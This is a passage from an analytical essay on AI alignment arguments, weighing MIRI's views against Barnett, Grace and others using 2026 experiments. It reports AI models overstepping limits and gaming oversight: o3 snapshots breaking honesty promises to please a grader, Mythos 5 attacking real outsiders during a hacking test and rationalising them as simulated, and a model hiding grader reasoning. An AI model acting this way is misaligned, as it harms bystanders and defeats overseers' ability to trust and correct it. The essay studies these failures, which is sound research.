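Katja Grace made a different objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Nobody can write down a rule for what makes a picture a human face, yet networks trained on photographs can generate faces that pass for real, without omitting features such as the nose. Grace asks why training should fail to capture human values if it can capture a complicated, fuzzy concept like this so accurately.

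A trained AI might get its goals through the same kind of learning that gave it the concept of a face, so it isn't enough for MIRI to reply that this concerns only understanding, which it has always granted. A better reply is that a face generator produces typical faces, close to those in its training data, whereas an agent with a goal looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers searched for the images that a network most confidently labels as a particular object, they often found patterns that look like static to a person. The network was accurate on photographs, but the search had reached images very different from photographs. Carlsmith's extremal Goodhart is the same problem with values instead of images.

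This answer works well for an AI that maximises a fixed, learned score, but less well for one that acts more like the generator and does what a decent person would typically do. An AI clever enough to search that hard would presumably also know that static is not a face. As with the seed AI, that knowledge helps only if the AI's goal refers to faces as it now understands them, rather than to the old score. Grace's objection therefore weakens the claim that values are too complicated for training to capture, and the strength of the reply depends on how hard future systems will optimise. Builders are pushing towards more optimisation. Højmark and colleagues note that the leading companies are massively scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a network tries things out and gets a reward for results, whether or not its methods resemble anything a person would do.

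### When the grader and the developers disagree

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to find out what reinforcement learning makes a model pursue. Training uses a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. Ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that follows its developers' intentions from one that seeks the grader's approval, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

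The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor. The models were snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

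| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that cared about its developers' wishes would show the reverse pattern, since the leadership wanted honesty in the first condition and completion in the second. The team found a similar trend with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please one particular party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

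This experiment comes closer than the others from 2026 to testing for caring directly. The late snapshot had learned what its developers supposedly wanted, but its choices followed what the grader supposedly wanted. The measure can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. It also doesn't show how finished products behave, because companies normally add safety training. There are signs of the same habit elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 increasingly reasoned about graders during training without putting this into words, and that suppressing the corresponding internal pattern changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

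The result supports items 18 to 20 of Yudkowsky's list better than item 16. In item 16, he predicts that training will not instil a desire for the thing it measures, yet more training made o3 follow the scoring process more closely. This looks like the behaviour of the network in items 18 to 20, which learns to want a good score and is dangerous because a good score doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

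More varied training would probably have corrected the agent that ran to the right, since moving the coin exposes the mistake. Grader-seeking is harder to expose this way, because a model that predicts its grader well can score as highly in a new environment as one that shares its developers' aims. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to strengthen grader-seeking, because pleasing the grader earns reward in many different environments. The broad moral training proposed under Barnett's post might then reinforce the wrong motive. If that training rewarded good conduct accurately enough, a grader-seeking model would still behave like one that shared its developers' aims, at least while it believed a grader was watching.

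### What a model does and what it calls harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and it described the people it was targeting as simulated. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

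Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. They stopped the model just before the attack and edited its summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it carry on. Once about four pieces of evidence had been added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When it was allowed to carry on, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

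So Mythos 5 could say that the attack was harmful, but this made no visible difference to what it did. This is what we would expect if MIRI is right, but complete indifference is not the only explanation. A model may judge well when asked a question but never raise that question itself during a long task. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found supported the convenient answer that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive is finishing the task.

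An agent that gave harm no weight would have little use for excuses, so Mythos 5 may have had some concern for people but a stronger drive to finish. Or training could have taught it to produce acceptable-sounding reasons. Its response to the edits is stronger evidence, and suggests that it was far more sensitive to what it was allowed to do than to who would get hurt. Sixteen pieces of evidence about a real victim did not reduce the attacks, but adding a written prohibition as well cut the rate from 100% to 12%.

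### Better behaviour in newer models

Some results from the same investigation are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never attacked in the replays. The researchers also put eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to attack an outsider. They then examined the reasons the models gave for stopping short.

| Model | Attempted an attack on an outsider | Main reason for not doing so |
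|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is the kind of change one would hope to see if ordinary training can make a model act on what it knows about harm. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's stated reason for stopping was mostly that something was in its way, so its score is weak evidence of restraint. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 32%, which is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it may not have been willing to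 harm a victim it thought was real.

Awareness of being tested also makes the good results harder to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. In these exercises, a model that holds back because it suspects a test looks the same as one that holds back because it doesn't want to hurt anyone. Planting beliefs through training, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, might distinguish the two. If two copies of Opus 5.5 held opposite beliefs about what graders reward and what its developers want, and the model cared about the developers' wishes, both copies should do what they believe the developers want, even when they expect a lower score.

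## Whether language models count against the view

Researchers still lack a good test of whether a language model cares about what people want, but these models plainly understand a great deal about it. In 2023, GPT-4 gave sensible answers to everyday moral questions, sooner than MIRI's writers had expected. That October, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should therefore consider alignment (making an AI pursue what people want) somewhat easier than they used to.

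### What Barnett claimed

Barnett argues that MIRI's writers expected value specification to be hard, and that language models have made it much easier. He says he is not accusing them of having expected AIs to misunderstand human values, and he agrees that they always saw an extra difficulty in making an AI care about those values.

An AI that merely understands human values may lie about them or stay silent, so its builders can't necessarily use what it knows. Someone who has solved value specification has a function they can consult about any outcome. Barnett thought GPT-4 was on its way to being such a function, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. Builders could use such answers to score another AI's actions, but they would still have to make the second AI care about the score. In the comments on his post,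 Barnett said that a complete solution to that problem probably required, at the very least, an understanding of networks' inner workings that nobody was close to having.

Martin Randall, a commenter, argued that GPT-4's ability to put human values into a usable form would have seemed like progress in 2007. People knew then that a superintelligence could do this, but an unfriendly one would kill everyone first. GPT-4 did a decent job of it, and everyone was still alive. Randall did not find this very comforting, because by his count it dealt with only about half of one of the 43 lethal problems on Yudkowsky's list, leaving about 42.5.

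### The broom and the cauldron

Barnett's best textual evidence is a 2017 talk by Soares. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

Suppose Mickey's broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and is 99% sure that the cauldron is full. Adding another bucket of water that raises its confidence to 99.9% increases its expected score by 0.009, and spilling water on the floor doesn't lower the score. GPT-4 could easily have told Mickey that he had forgotten to include the floor in the score.

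Bensinger replied that the example shows how hard it is, even for a small task, to rank outcomes so that an AI maximising the ranking does the job without serious harm, and was never about an AI misunderstanding the word "fill". This is a difficulty of specification, so the reply partly confirms Barnett's reading. But the reply also raises a problem that a list of forgotten items doesn't fix. A broom that loses points for wet floors still gains points by making it ever more certain that the cauldron is full, and may do so in a way that neither Mickey nor GPT-4 thought to penalise.

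In the same talk, Soares said most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values and connecting it properly to the part of the AI that searches for high-scoring actions. Barnett takes this to mean that MIRI saw both tasks as serious problems. He also quotes Arbital's description of complexity of value as a central difficulty of "value identification". According to a speculative passage in another Arbital entry, a function that could take a physical description of the universe and return its true value would probably solve the whole problem.

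Bensinger objected that Arbital's entry on value identification is only three sentences long and doesn't make clear whether it means identifying good outcomes in the AI's beliefs or in its goals. Soares pointed to the abstract of his value-learning paper, where he warned that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. The warning shows that he worried about whether an AI would care about human values, as Barnett had already granted, but not that he thought specifying those values was easy. John Wentworth, a researcher who defended MIRI in the same discussion, thought its view hadn't changed since 2016 but conceded that nobody had explained the hard parts particularly clearly. Barnett is right that MIRI's writers presented specification as hard, but the quotations don't establish how much of the total difficulty they attributed to it.

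### How much MIRI should change its mind

Soares estimated that choosing a goal worth aiming at was less than 20% of the problem. He had written before that most of the problem was pointing a powerful mind at any goal at all. He also recalled predicting, in a conversation with AI company researchers around the end of 2021, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. Randall replied that GPT-3 had appeared in 2020, so Soares might already have changed his mind before that conversation.

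Soares's percentage can make the progress sound smaller than it is, because a good outcome requires both parts to succeed. Suppose someone thought specification had a 50% chance of success and that, if it succeeded, making the AI care had a 5% chance, for an overall chance of 2.5%. If GPT-4 raises the chance for specification to 80%, the overall chance becomes 4%. Barnett could fairly say that success is now 1.6 times as likely, even though Soares could still fairly say that humanity will almost certainly fail.

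Yudkowsky argued that an AI's ability to predict human judgements well should not raise anyone's hopes much. He wrote that shaping what an AI predicts is theoretically straightforward, but shaping what it prefers is not. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might well include the bearings, but improving them is no reason to expect that anyone can build it. The comparison illustrates his position but doesn't support it, because perpetual motion is physically impossible, whereas nobody has found a law that prevents training from shaping preferences.

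He did say that recent AI had changed his views, mostly by making him less hopeful. He saw the arrival of AI through deep learning as a huge reason for pessimism, because such networks are so opaque. He also saw a small reason for hope, which was that language models might end up at the centre of AI and make human-readable sentences an essential part of how an AI thinks. One critic, who posts as gallabytes, made the same suggestion with more enthusiasm. But a model can leave things out of its written reasoning, as Claude Fable 5 did.

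Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans in general science. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Barnett suspects that specifying objectives seemed so hard partly because language understanding was expected to come so late. If AI masters language only just before it becomes dangerous, that understanding comes too late to help people specify its objectives.

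### Understanding before danger

An unnamed commenter drew the strongest conclusion from this point in the 2024 discussion below Yudkowsky's essay about wishes. The commenter said the earlier assumption was that an AI had to understand people before it could care about them, but that any AI able to understand them would also be able to kill them. But AIs came to understand people before they were able to kill them, the commenter argued, so training can now use that understanding as a target.

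This seriously weakens the seed AI argument. But the same commenter warned that several inner mechanisms could meet the new target, including deception, real caring and something he called detachment. The late snapshot of o3 that followed its grader shows that a model can use a good understanding of its developers' wishes for other ends.

Bensinger doubted that a model's moral knowledge helps even this much. He wrote that a program could contain the short instruction "ask GPT-4 what's good", but it could equally contain an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. Nobody thinks, he argued, that phoning a friend or even a moral philosopher solves part of the alignment problem.

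Other commenters answered that a person on the phone is slow, lacks context and may be less intelligent than the AI asking for advice, whereas builders can make a language model part of the AI itself. They are right that this is a practical difference, because a language model can score millions of training attempts, which no philosopher could do. But Bensinger is right that the score doesn't make the AI care about being good.

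Yudkowsky raised a different objection, that he wouldn't want a model's idea of human morality to govern a superintelligence anyway. He would aim for more modest qualities, such as corrigibility or having little impact on the world. He argued that these aren't in the training data because people don't have such values. One reader replied that people do write about them. By Yudkowsky's own distinction between understanding a value and caring about it, that should be enough for a model to *understand* corrigibility, since one can learn a concept from people who don't live by it. Whether training can then make the model corrigible is the same kind of question as whether it can make a model care about the human values it understands.

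### A short pointer to a complicated thing

According to a commenter's summary of the disagreement, which Barnett accepted, Yudkowsky says that human values are complicated, so an AI is unlikely to acquire them by chance. Barnett says that a few words of code can now refer to those values, so the AI needs very little information.

Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that a function has to exist somewhere in the physical world, where an AI can tamper with it, for example by drugging a person whose job is to press a button. Barnett thought supervisors could almost always stay in control, because checking work is usually easier than doing it and they could use other AI tools to help.

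Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, asked Barnett what the AI would be trying to achieve. It might want outcomes that the judging model calls good, outcomes that the model would call good if nobody had tampered with it, or outcomes that really are good. Barnett chose the second. That rules out tampering with the model, but Kokotajlo pointed out that the AI could still exploit the model's mistakes. If the AI reads a paper containing some harmful text that the model happens to rate very highly, the AI has reason to keep producing that text.

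Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thought the length of the pointer was the wrong thing to measure. A better model of the world makes everything easier to refer to, including goals that nobody wants. What matters is how simple the right goal is compared with its rivals. Suppose training favours simple goals, and the chance of getting each one halves with every extra bit needed to pick it out. If K is the number of bits, then

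odds of the right goal against a rival = 2^(K_rival − K_right).

If the right goal takes 30 bits to specify and a rival takes 20, the odds of the right goal over the rival are 1 to 1,024. If a better world model removes 10 bits from both, the odds stay the same. There are also many rivals, because an AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training so that it can pursue that goal later.

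Hubinger's point defeats the simple version of Barnett's argument, in which a short pointer is enough, but it doesn't show that the odds are bad. The odds depend on numbers nobody has measured, and Hubinger thought it unclear whether a deceptive goal would be simpler than a goal of plain prediction. The formula also treats training as a draw from all the goals that fit the data, weighted only by simplicity. A later commenter observed that such a draw would almost never produce any particular goal that people had chosen in advance, even one much simpler than human values. So that argument depends little on how complex human values are. The commenter added that in practice people have no trouble training machines to compute very complicated functions, and that the difficulty is in making the right one serve as the AI's values.

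### Predicting what people want and doing it

Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and preference is harder to apply to a system that also acts. In 2024, a commenter called cubefox pointed out that language models trained to follow instructions work out what someone wants and, to a large extent, do it. Barnett agreed, and complained that MIRI's defenders kept treating his claim about what models *do* as a claim about what they understand.

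Alex Turner, an AI researcher, asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. One answer was that "predictor" describes its output, a set of probabilities for the next word. That description fits a language model whatever its motives, so it can't settle the question. Vojta Kovařík, who shares MIRI's general view, conceded that current models care about our preferences. He said the problem was always to make *powerful* AIs care robustly, so that they generalise correctly and don't break down under much stronger optimisation. He would change his mind if developers could make models that users can't trick into breaking their rules, without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

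For a chatbot, predicting a helpful answer and giving one are nearly the same. But an AI that can use tools may take an action even though it predicts that people would condemn it, as Mythos 5 did in the simulated replays. If a model only predicts our preferences, its predictions should stay accurate while it does whatever else earns reward. Researchers can look for this pattern with experiments like the one on o3, so Turner's question has an answer, though the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

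### How accurate the values have to be

Steven Byrnes, a researcher, thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". On his reading, Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI meant something closer to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. A random person can supply the first kind, but Byrnes thought that finding the second would take new moral ideas and as much originality as a new scientific theory, which put it far beyond GPT-4. AI systems have since proved major new theorems, so it is no longer safe to assume that they lack originality in general.

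Barnett considers the higher standard unfair. Yudkowsky's essay about wishes refers to "all the judgments you would make", which an ordinary brain contains. Yudkowsky also once wrote that by alignment he didn't mean anything ideal, and that even "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1" was too much to ask of current techniques. Arbital recommended starting with an AI limited to particular tasks, such as curing cancer, which wouldn't need a full account of what is good, though it still described this as "insanely difficult".

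Soares replied that ordinary people can't directly name anything it would be safe for a superintelligence to maximise, however well they answer moral dilemmas. He said they might do it indirectly, by telling the AI to work out what careful people would choose. But he wanted the instruction to refer to real people and not to GPT-4's model of them, because small flaws in that model's philosophical reasoning could lead to large differences in its final recommendations. He doubted that upcoming models, if trained only on text from before 1990, would propose such indirect methods when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He admitted that this only partly tests the ability he had in mind.

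The required accuracy also depends on what an AI can do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that GPT-4 had learned to give answers that people approve of when they have little time to think. This mostly works while the optimisation is weak, but he expected the problem of the literal-minded genie to return in a different way under much stronger optimisation. David Krueger, an AI researcher, similarly argued that the same values might be safe in a chatbot but dangerous in a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit any difference between its values and ours.

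In an essay on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be, Carlsmith argues that even an AI with alien motives could follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. The distance agent, which behaves well until an explosion becomes an option, is a crude example. On Carlsmith's approach, builders need an AI that behaves acceptably in the situations it will actually face, which is much easier to build than one that would create a good future if it had unlimited power. But they also have to know which situations those are, and an AI that keeps getting more capable will keep finding new options, some of them as harmful as the explosion.

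### Barnett's two tests

In 2024, Barnett suggested to Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's theory might predict no trouble until AI was far more capable than GPT-4. If so, the theory would not be refuted, but Barnett wanted to know what level of capability Yudkowsky had in mind. Barnett described two possible observations and asked whether either would contradict the theory.

One was a model about as intelligent as a person in the top 1% on long computer-based tasks. It could do a variety of remote jobs and pursue goals coherently for several months, while carrying out instructions as intended and letting people shut it down or modify it. Late-2026 systems partly meet this description. The best are well past that level of ability in mathematics. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to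 27 hours, or a little over three working days, only about half the time. Their conduct is also uneven. Mythos 5 made attacks against explicit instructions, which is the blatant disobedience that Barnett's description rules out, while Opus 5.5 made none. The replays did not test whether a model would let people shut it down.

The other was a world in which everyone is still alive and AI does much of the economy's work, including scientific research. In that world, AI has also developed nanotechnology so advanced that shops sell strawberries identical down to their cells. AI already does a growing share of research, but no shops sell such strawberries.

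An AI that safely completed the strawberry task would be much stronger evidence against Yudkowsky than an obedient remote worker, because an AI that can invent that kind of nanotechnology could probably also kill everyone. The obedient remote worker is consistent with his theory, since he expects an AI that behaves well in training to stop behaving well only once it is that dangerous. But if good behaviour below that level is weak evidence against his theory, then bad behaviour below it, including the attacks by Mythos 5, is weak evidence for it.
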